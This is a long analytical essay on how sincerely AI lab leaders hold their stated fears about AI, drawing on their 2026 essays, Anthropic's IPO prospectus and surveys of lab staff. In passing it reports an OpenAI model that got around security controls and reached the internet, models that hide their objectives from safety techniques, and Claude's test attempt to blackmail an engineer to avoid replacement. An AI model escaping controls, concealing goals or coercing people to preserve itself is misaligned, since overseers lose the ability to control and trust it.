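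Zuckerberg is the least alarmed of the five. In 2017 he called people who drew up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". By July 2024, in an essay defending free models, he described catastrophic "science fiction scenarios" as a category of harm that developers should guard against, and a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He opposed Amodei's call in 2026 for the industry to slow down. Meta makes its money from advertising, and warnings about AI are unlikely to attract its customers. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders can't remove him for sounding worried, and he has been consistent for nearly a decade. Both facts suggest that his optimism is mostly genuine, though his large shareholding still gives him a financial reason to express it.

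Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the labs most of their chips, has also opposed slowing down. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. In January 2026 he argued that talk of the end of the world had done real damage, and that chief executives who asked governments for regulation had a conflict of interest. Huang has a conflict of interest too, because Nvidia's sales depend on the labs training ever larger models.

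### The essays of 2026

Amodei published more about the dangers of AI in 2026 than any of his rivals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies in Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", were more valuable than its warnings. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrayed governments as slow and called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations of regulatory capture and of marketing through fear.

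Amodei told Big Technology for its 2025 profile, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to make his points "more forcefully, more publicly". If so, he could have become more outspoken without changing his view of the eventual danger.

"We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. Mint reports that Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some agreement that included China. Altman also promised independent evaluators. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records reactions ranging from calling the proposal a marketing ploy before the share sale to calling it much too weak for the danger. Support from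 Altman and Musk is some evidence against the marketing theory, since Amodei's rivals had no reason to help Anthropic sell shares, but they did have an interest in slowing a competitor.

#### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in "Perplexity and Intelligence" that labs use perplexity to measure how far AI has advanced. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. The model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely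 words.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki conceded that labs' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter for safety because a model that predicts text no better than before may still become more dangerous when it has longer to think. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, which come from its internal code.

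Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in an essay of 30 November, "People must remain in control of the future". They wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become, and argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position" for him.

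OpenAI's post of May 2023 had already included the idea of a limit on capability. But that post would have given an international authority the power to inspect the labs, whereas the 2026 essay relies on standards agreed among the companies. The essay gives governments no specific role, and Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Although their stated fear had grown sharper since the 2023 Senate hearing, they now proposed a remedy that was easier for OpenAI to accept. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as wanting shared standards so that cautious companies don't suffer a competitive disadvantage.

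#### Amodei's second essay

Hours earlier on the same day, Amodei had published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought that no one should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves, and he set out five principles for a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. After a big jump in capability, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. Authorities could block training or release if a lab's safeguards were inadequate for the model's abilities.

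In 2024 Amodei worried about letting California's attorney general go to court before a model had caused any harm. By November 2026 he wanted authorities to be able to stop a lab from training a model. This is the largest shift in any leader's policy position in these years, and it went against a company's usual interest in avoiding regulation. Stricter rules might still favour Anthropic over smaller rivals. The timing fits his forecast, though. In August 2024 he told Newsom to expect serious misuse in one to three years.

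Amodei's description of the risk was more reassuring than the remedy he proposed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that good choices could make the risks "very small". One person could believe this and also believe there is a 25% chance that things go really badly, though the two sound very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% if companies and governments choose well and 40% if they choose badly. If there is a 39% chance that they choose well, the overall risk is about 25% (0.39 × 2% + 0.61 × 40%). A listener who hears only about good choices misses the 61% chance of bad ones in this example. A chief executive can therefore give audiences different impressions of the danger without saying anything false.

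In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks for a better argument that the risks can be made as small as Amodei says. He points out that Amodei has to take this position, because otherwise his company's strategy of building dangerous technology responsibly makes no sense. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly for fear that authoritarian states would get ahead, but that reason would not apply if they paused too. Amodei's answer would help to separate his view of the danger from his view of what is politically possible.

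Lotz writes that, according to her colleague Madison Mills, a view has spread among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. If the report is right, he publicly sounds more cautious about this risk than some of the people who work for him. A chief executive who told voters that they would soon hand power to his company's AI systems would face an outcry that an anonymous engineer would not.

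### Setting conduct beside words

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. It removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors pressed ahead. Five months later he signed Pacing the Frontier, which makes the same argument. A person very afraid of AI could sincerely agree with it, but a company raising billions of dollars would also have a financial reason to accept it.

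That same month, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic kept these limits although they were already costing it money, but it dropped another limit that might have cost it far more later. Neither decision alone is a good guide to how sincere its leaders are.

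In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He was close to completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to release new models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that he delayed the launch for more tests, and that after almost a week they showed the model was weaker than feared. Amodei called the decision "painful". It was a good test of whether he would listen to staff under pressure, but the delay was so short that it did the company little harm.

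The delays of 2026 were longer. OpenAI paused its training after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve alignment. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

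A lab whose model has just escaped its controls has little choice but to stop and fix them, because carrying on would risk another attack, lawsuits and the anger of regulators. OpenAI's pauses show that its leaders took the incidents seriously, but they reveal little about what those leaders fear from future models. A delay without an incident is better evidence of sincere concern about the future. Even so, Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and it was about to sell shares to investors who would not want that to happen again.

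Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. By the LinkedIn headcounts Trask used to calculate signing rates, that is somewhat more than 2% of the company. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, though security and safety research are exempt. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long, so Amodei was asking rivals to accept a much longer wait than he had yet imposed on his own researchers, though the law would bind him too.

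Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see training begin. The company also decides for itself what counts as safety research. Its new products arrived on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and two more models came out ten days before the shares began trading. The post still accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

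Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay eventually cost the company 5% of six weeks' revenue at that rate, the loss would be about $390 million, or around 2% of one quarter's revenue. The loss could be much larger if a rival used the time to take the lead. In October, Amodei said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months. If so, holding it back is better evidence of his sincerity than the six-week delay.

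Investors did not appear to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The essay may also have helped advertise the product. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei mentioned that his company was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work.

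### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had sent the securities regulator a confidential draft prospectus. The public version appeared on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The lawyers and executives who wrote it faced two sources of pressure.

Securities law gives companies selling shares reasons to disclose risks. People who bought in the offering can sue over a missing or false warning without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and American courts are slower to punish an optimistic forecast when the same document contained specific cautions. Companies also have a financial reason to reassure investors, because buyers pay more for a company that sounds in control of its product, and a higher share price makes the founders and staff richer.

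Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI argued that the filing would make talk of existential risk a disadvantage for the company for the first time. For five years the subject had helped set Anthropic apart from its rivals. Now its officers and directors would have to sign a document describing the risk, and four of the largest banks would have to vouch for it.

#### How much space it gives to risk

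Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, or about 28%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, according to the chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

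Length is weak evidence of alarm, however. The next longest section in Mills's chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not usually considered an existential risk. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks. For example, the company has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use quickly.

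#### Does it play the danger down?

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk "only in the passive voice", treats AI alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks this is because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company.

Many headlines said Anthropic had warned in its IPO filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the company described this as a concern that people have raised, "both within our organization" and among outside researchers, regulators and others, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The concern covers systems developed without enough safeguards, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy. Anthropic does not quite say in that passage that it shares the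 concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science but did not sign the filing, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at above 10%.

This wording also has a legal advantage. A court could find a forecast misleading, but it could hardly dispute that people inside Anthropic have raised the concern, since several had done so in public. The statement would be true whatever the directors believed, so it can't be used as evidence of their views.

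Mowshowitz's wider complaint is harder to defend, because elsewhere the company describes dangers as its own. Nolan quotes it as saying that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaviour in those models could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". Mills quotes it admitting that model capabilities may advance faster than its ability to make them safe. An investor who understood these specific claims would be more worried than one who read only that some people fear extinction.

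The bleakest warning is probably Anthropic's statement that a catastrophic AI accident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. This suggests that the company sees more than a slight danger in its product, though lawyers have a reason to include any loss that insurance would not cover.

Accounts of the filing differ on blackmail. Mills reports a warning that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. International Business Times UK reports that the concern is about advanced future systems and that Anthropic does not allege Claude does this now. Mills's version fits tests Anthropic had published in 2025, in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. A filing that described such behaviour only as a future risk would fit Mowshowitz's reading.

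The prospectus's reassuring passages are mostly outside its risk section. The founders told shareholders that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI "and avoid its dangers". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* took the prospectus to suggest that Anthropic was the company best placed to handle the risk. By that reasoning, greater danger makes Anthropic more necessary. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, was more critical. He told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for ever more autonomous systems even though it admitted that its safety work might fall behind.

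Mowshowitz also wrote that the company played down its willingness to pay for safety. But according to Tech Trenches, it had told investors that it recently delayed training a new model by more than a month, and that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. The announcement on 30 November presented the same delay to the public as responsible leadership, a description that is also accurate but suits a different audience.

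#### The price of speaking out

Anthropic warned investors that powerful politicians had criticized its executives' statements and policy positions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, such as investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. The company did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel" in September. It expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

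This passage is a problem for critics who think the labs gain from sounding alarmed, because by late 2026 Amodei's warnings were exposing Anthropic to real losses and he continued to make them. The warnings also had commercial benefits. In his November essay, Amodei recalled having new recruits tell the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and finding that those companies then took more interest in it. If the warnings attract the researchers Anthropic needs, they might be worth some trouble with the White House. The prospectus shows that speaking out has a cost, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the cost exceeds the benefit.

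OpenAI's investors can't yet make the same comparison. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's prospectus would be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares, and in September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on OpenAI's listing. OpenAI had apparently still not published a prospectus by the start of December. It doesn't need to yet, because it plans no listing before 2027 and a company can keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

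### What a change of audience can reveal

If a company's prospectus described risk more gravely than its leaders do in speeches, that would suggest they normally play risk down, while a calmer prospectus would suggest they exaggerate. Anthropic's prospectus was calmer about extinction than Amodei had been on podcasts, but it was more specific than he usually was about models that hide their objectives and safety research that might fail.

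A leader who was sincerely frightened and wanted a good price for the shares would also have approved the calmer passage, so it isn't proof that Amodei exaggerates elsewhere, though Sacks and other critics could take it that way. Lawyers would have produced much the same mixture anyway, because they prefer facts they can document to predictions they can't. In the earlier model, speakers understate their beliefs by an amount that shrinks as the penalty for dishonesty grows. A prospectus raises the penalty for misstating whether a model broke into someone's system much more than it raises the penalty for being vague about the end of the world.

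The pressure of speaking publicly shows most clearly in what executives emphasise and which remedies they propose. Altman asked one committee for licences and told another that government approval would be disastrous, and Anthropic described one delay to investors as a cost and to everyone else as a virtue. The pressure shows much less in the underlying claim that AI could be catastrophic, which Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis have each made to several kinds of audience over several years.

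Executives' consistency across audiences doesn't prove that they believe what they say. All these audiences were public and may have pushed them in the same direction, and motivated reasoning would affect what they told each one. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press would answer much of the question if it were documented, but the only evidence for it is his word.

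A lawsuit between Musk and Altman made public a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost certainly no. The email matches what Altman was writing on his blog that year, which suggests that his early public fears were real. But Musk was rich and known to be afraid of AI, and Altman hoped he would fund a new laboratory.

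## Surveys of people who work at the labs

Several people have made confident but conflicting claims about what lab staff who have not signed public statements think. In February 2026 Axios wrote that most people at the AI companies remained "bullish" about steering the technology without damage to society. In September Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise very capable models, wrote that many lab staff "desperately want to slow down", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Neither Axios nor Marks cited a survey.

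If Marks is right about seniority, managers at the labs worry more about risk than engineers do, contrary to the usual view. No published survey can test his claim, because none has asked the labs' leaders and technical staff the same question about risk and reported their answers separately. Existing studies combine the two groups, leave out leaders, or ask about something other than the risk itself.

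### Two early surveys

The earliest figures by employer come from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (38%). One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30%. The other question asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%.

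Respondents from MIRI averaged about 80% on the question about AI systems, and those from OpenAI about 21%. Both groups were tiny. Only 27 people named an employer, of whom five worked at MIRI and the other 22 at OpenAI or one of three research organisations. Nobody named DeepMind, although Bensinger had asked a contact there to pass the survey on. He wanted replies only from people who researched long-term risk, so the answers don't cover engineers elsewhere in OpenAI. He also didn't separate managers from researchers.

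The wording left a lot of room for interpretation. One respondent answered 50% but said a narrower reading of the question would lower the figure to about 15%. Bensinger removed names before publishing the answers, but he could see who some respondents were. He warned that respondents' knowledge of his views might have influenced their answers.

Bensinger had also predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put the risk from unsolved safety problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He thought the field had changed since 2017, but he was well connected in it and still overestimated his colleagues' concern. Marks could also be overestimating how concerned his own colleagues are.

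For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists what labs should do, but not how great the danger was. In spring 2023 they invited 92 people to rate 50 proposed safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 51 anonymous respondents, 25 worked at labs, a category that included Microsoft. The average rating was 1.54 among lab respondents, compared with 1.36 among people in civil society and 1.16 among academics.

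Lab employees supported safety practices slightly more than outsiders did, but some of the 50 statements described what labs already did, so employees could have agreed with them just because they approved of their employer. The difference is also less certain than the paper's statistical test implies. The test compares every possible pair of answers from two groups. With 25 lab respondents and 13 academics, its statistic could not exceed 325 (25 × 13) if each person counted once, but the paper reports 325,295. Schuett and colleagues must have pooled the individual ratings, and treating dozens of ratings from one person as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

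Lab respondents differed from others on particular practices, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They were less supportive of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4, compared with 1.9 for others) and of notifying a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society). They were the most supportive of having labs scrutinise one another's models (1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society). Financial interest could explain their weaker support for pauses and government notification, but it is a poor explanation for wanting rivals to inspect an unreleased product. This suggests that lab staff trusted other labs' engineers more than they trusted officials.

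### Interviews since 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited (about 14%) in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. All eleven were research scientists. The interviewers kept participants anonymous and let them review their quotes before publication.

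Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants attributed this difference to what people inside the labs had seen. One former lab researcher said people there had watched a series of confident arguments about what AI could never do turn out to be false. Others said that academics who believe in the technology tend to leave for the labs. Sceptics said companies that answer to investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

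The social pressure the interviewees described was stronger in universities. One lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that raising it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Inside the labs, managers encouraged discussion. Another lab researcher, Participant 6, said "the leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Participant 6 seemed calmer than those leaders and expected AI research to be automated gradually.

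This somewhat supports Marks's claim about seniority and counts against the idea that executives hide their worries from staff. But it rests on the impressions of people who volunteered to talk about an AI takeoff, and Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. They interviewed no lab leaders, so the leaders' views are second-hand. They used Claude to sort the answers for their charts, and one author identified the interview themes without a second reader to check them.

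In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had released 12 of the 22 interviews when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

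Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented. Some interviewees had spoken out before, including Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both signed the Right to Warn letter. Adding up letters, interviews and press quotes would therefore count some worried people more than once.

The estimates from these named employees do not clearly show that technical staff are more worried than lab leaders. Nanda's floor of 10% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% are below Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20%, but Irving's 50% is higher than either chief executive's figure. The comparison is rough because Amodei's figure covers more than extinction and Hubinger's covers only the next decade.

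### What labs ask their own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. The company, which then had about 3,000 employees, published their worries about losing skills and jobs. It did not report asking them about catastrophe.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and concluded that the risk of the model automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

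Asking staff was reasonable, since they use the model every day and the tests had stopped being informative. But 16 people is a small sample. If a random sample of that size split evenly, the true share among all staff could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. The respondents were also judging their employer's product for their employer, and an alarming answer could have led to more safeguards or a delay. In this case, technical staff's opinions became the company's stated risk view, so outsiders would struggle to see any difference between the two.

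Companies and staff have both answered questions about whistleblowing, though not the same ones. The Future of Life Institute sends the companies a questionnaire when it grades them. The version in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. For the previous round, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that OpenAI pointed to a published policy, while xAI and Anthropic had policies they kept private. These are official answers, and a company is unlikely to volunteer that its staff distrust its whistleblowing system.

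Insiders gave a less reassuring account. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for the labs to publish their policies, reports from interviews that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policies. Both accounts can be true, since a company can have a policy that its employees don't trust. But the appeal comes from campaigners and doesn't give a figure for "many".

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has since opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI promises a report but won't rank companies, which removes one motive for respondents to flatter their employer. Every question is optional, including where the respondent works, so leaders could answer without anyone knowing.

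AIWI also has to screen out impostors without identifying respondents. It asks questions that only an insider would find easy and watches for odd patterns in how people move through the survey. On its page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but then explains that it monitors metadata on how people complete the questions. These statements may be compatible if the monitoring records nothing about identity, but employees who fear being found out are especially likely to notice the apparent contradiction.

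The table covers the studies that asked lab employees about AI risk or how to handle it.

| Study | Lab respondents | Share who replied | Leaders separate? | Safety staff separate? | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | Some OpenAI staff | 38% | No | Only people working on long-term risk took part | Yes, to readers |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 25 | 55% | No | No | Yes |
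| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | 7 current, 4 former | 14% | No leaders took part | No | Yes |
| Palisade interviews, 2026 | 12 published, current and former | Recruited through contacts | No | Over-represented | No |

### Who replies

Surveys of the wider field are far larger, but they poll authors of research papers, most of whom have never worked at a frontier lab. According to Tech Brew (2025), University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 54% said AI had more benefits than risks and 9% said the opposite. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Almost four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

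The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Smartmania, respondents to its December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, gave an average estimate of 18% and a median of 10% for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 1,489 respondents were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

A low reply rate does harm when worry affects who replies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of whom (20%) are worried about catastrophe. A survey gets 100 replies, and worried people are three times as likely to answer as the others. If x is the reply rate among the unworried, then

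800x + 200 × 3x = 100

so x is 1/14, or about 7%, and the reply rate among the worried is about 21%. About 43 worried people and 57 unworried people reply. The survey reports that 43% of staff are worried, more than double the true share.

If worried staff answer a survey three times as often as their colleagues, and their true share is w, their measured share is 3w/(1 + 2w), which is too high. If they are afraid to answer and reply only a third as often as their colleagues, the measured share is too low.

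| True share worried | Measured, if the worried reply three times as often | Measured, if they reply a third as often |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |

The formula does not include the overall reply rate, so the bias would be the same if 20% had replied instead of 10%. A high reply rate still helps because it limits how lopsided the replies can be. If 700 of the 1,000 staff had answered, including all 200 worried people, the measured share of worried staff would be only 29%.

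Non-response could also create an apparent gap between leaders and staff where none exists. Suppose 20% of each group is worried. If worry triples the chance of replying among staff but has no effect among leaders, a survey would show 20% of leaders and 43% of staff worried. A reader who expects financial pressure to influence executives' answers could mistake this gap for evidence of it.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI research association, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to answer because he thought they took the perspective of people who fear AI doom. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a related concern, that unconcerned people gave up partway. It reports that 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and that the median estimate would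 still have been 5% even if all the dropouts had been the least concerned respondents. That calculation doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who never started.

Nobody knows how much the response rate to the December 2024 survey varied with people's views on risk. If those who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were three times as likely to answer as the others, about a quarter of the researchers contacted held that view, rather than the half suggested by the replies. A lab survey run by campaigners could be skewed in the same way, because the campaigners' name alone might attract worried staff and put off the rest.

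### A survey that could settle it

A decisive survey would need a full list of employees, which only the companies have, and someone to run it whom staff trusted not to pass their answers to managers. The independent evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised to admit in September 2026 might be suitable, if the companies agreed not to see individual replies.

The evaluators should invite a random sample of technical staff and every leader. They would need just under 300 answers from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 20% of one group and 30% of the other. The five labs may not have 300 people with authority to make commitments for a company, so nearly all the leaders would have to answer. If the evaluators published the answers of eight executives at one lab, readers would try to guess who said what, so they should pool leaders' answers across companies.

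Surveys should put the same question to every respondent, with a defined outcome and a date, such as the chance that AI will kill more than a billion people or permanently end human control by 2040. Separate questions should cover remedies, including a pause by the respondent's own lab alone and a pause that binds every lab.

To measure the pressure of speaking publicly, the evaluators could tell a random half of each group that only pooled figures will appear, and the other half that their answers will appear with their names. Suppose the leaders' average answer is 20% in the anonymous half and 10% in the named half, while the staff averages are 20% and 18%. Because the halves were chosen at random, the leaders' larger drop would be good evidence that speaking publicly affects them more. Some people in the named halves would refuse to answer, so the evaluators would also have to report refusals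 by group.

Some staff may not trust any promise of anonymity. A version of a method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 protects them even if their employer gets hold of the data. Each person is asked whether they put the risk above 10% and privately rolls a die. They say yes on a one, say no on a six and otherwise tell the truth. A yes therefore doesn't prove that the person puts the risk above 10%, but the evaluators can still estimate the overall share who do. If 40% say yes, about 17 points come from people who rolled a one. The other 23 come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so about 35% of staff put the risk above 10%. The evaluators would need more respondents than with a direct question because the die adds randomness.

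Evaluators also need to check whether the people who did not reply hold different views. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reply and 40% of them are worried. The evaluators could pick 60 of the 600 non-respondents at random and follow up with calls, reminders and payment. If all 60 answered and 20% were worried, the best estimate for the whole group would be 28% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%).

The evaluators could test whether the groups differ because they know different things by giving everyone the same short file of recent test results and incident reports, then asking for their risk estimates again to see whether the gap shrinks. Respondents could also guess how their colleagues and leaders would answer, which would test Marks's claim and the complaint that executives have lost touch.

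*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a collective walkout, suggests surveying lab researchers about a pledge to stop work that would take effect only if enough others joined. A similar question, asking whether staff would publicly back a pause if 5%, 20% or half of their colleagues did, would show how much of their public silence comes from waiting for one another.

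The evaluators would also have to ask the same people the same questions every year, including those who resign, to see whether those who left had been more worried than their colleagues all along. To look for motivated reasoning, they could add the exercise from the bargaining experiment and have a random half of respondents list the weak points in their lab's safety plan first.

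## Resignations, dismissals and anonymous accounts

Some lab insiders who made their views known resigned, lost their jobs, or risked losing them by talking to reporters. A person who gives up a salary or shares to deliver a warning is more likely to mean it than someone answering a survey, who gives up nothing.

The sacrifice someone makes by resigning shows how strongly they feel, but a person can feel strongly about a small risk. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may quit because she finds that intolerable, while a colleague who puts it at 50% may stay because he thinks his work lowers it. According to TheWrap, Marks said he remained at Anthropic because he thinks his work there reduces the risk.

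People who resign in public also differ from their colleagues in ways unrelated to their views on risk. A researcher who owns shares in a previous employer can resign more easily than one with a mortgage and a work visa. The public never hears from most people who leave. Anthropic had about 5,400 employees in July 2026, judging by the headcounts behind Trask's signing rates. If 5% of them left in a year, perhaps one or two of those 270 people would publicly blame the danger of AI. The others might have been bored, hired by a rival, or just as frightened without saying so publicly.

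Anonymous sources usually face milder consequences than named ones, and readers can't check who they are, what they saw or whether many of them work together.

### Jan Leike and OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. In their announcement, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

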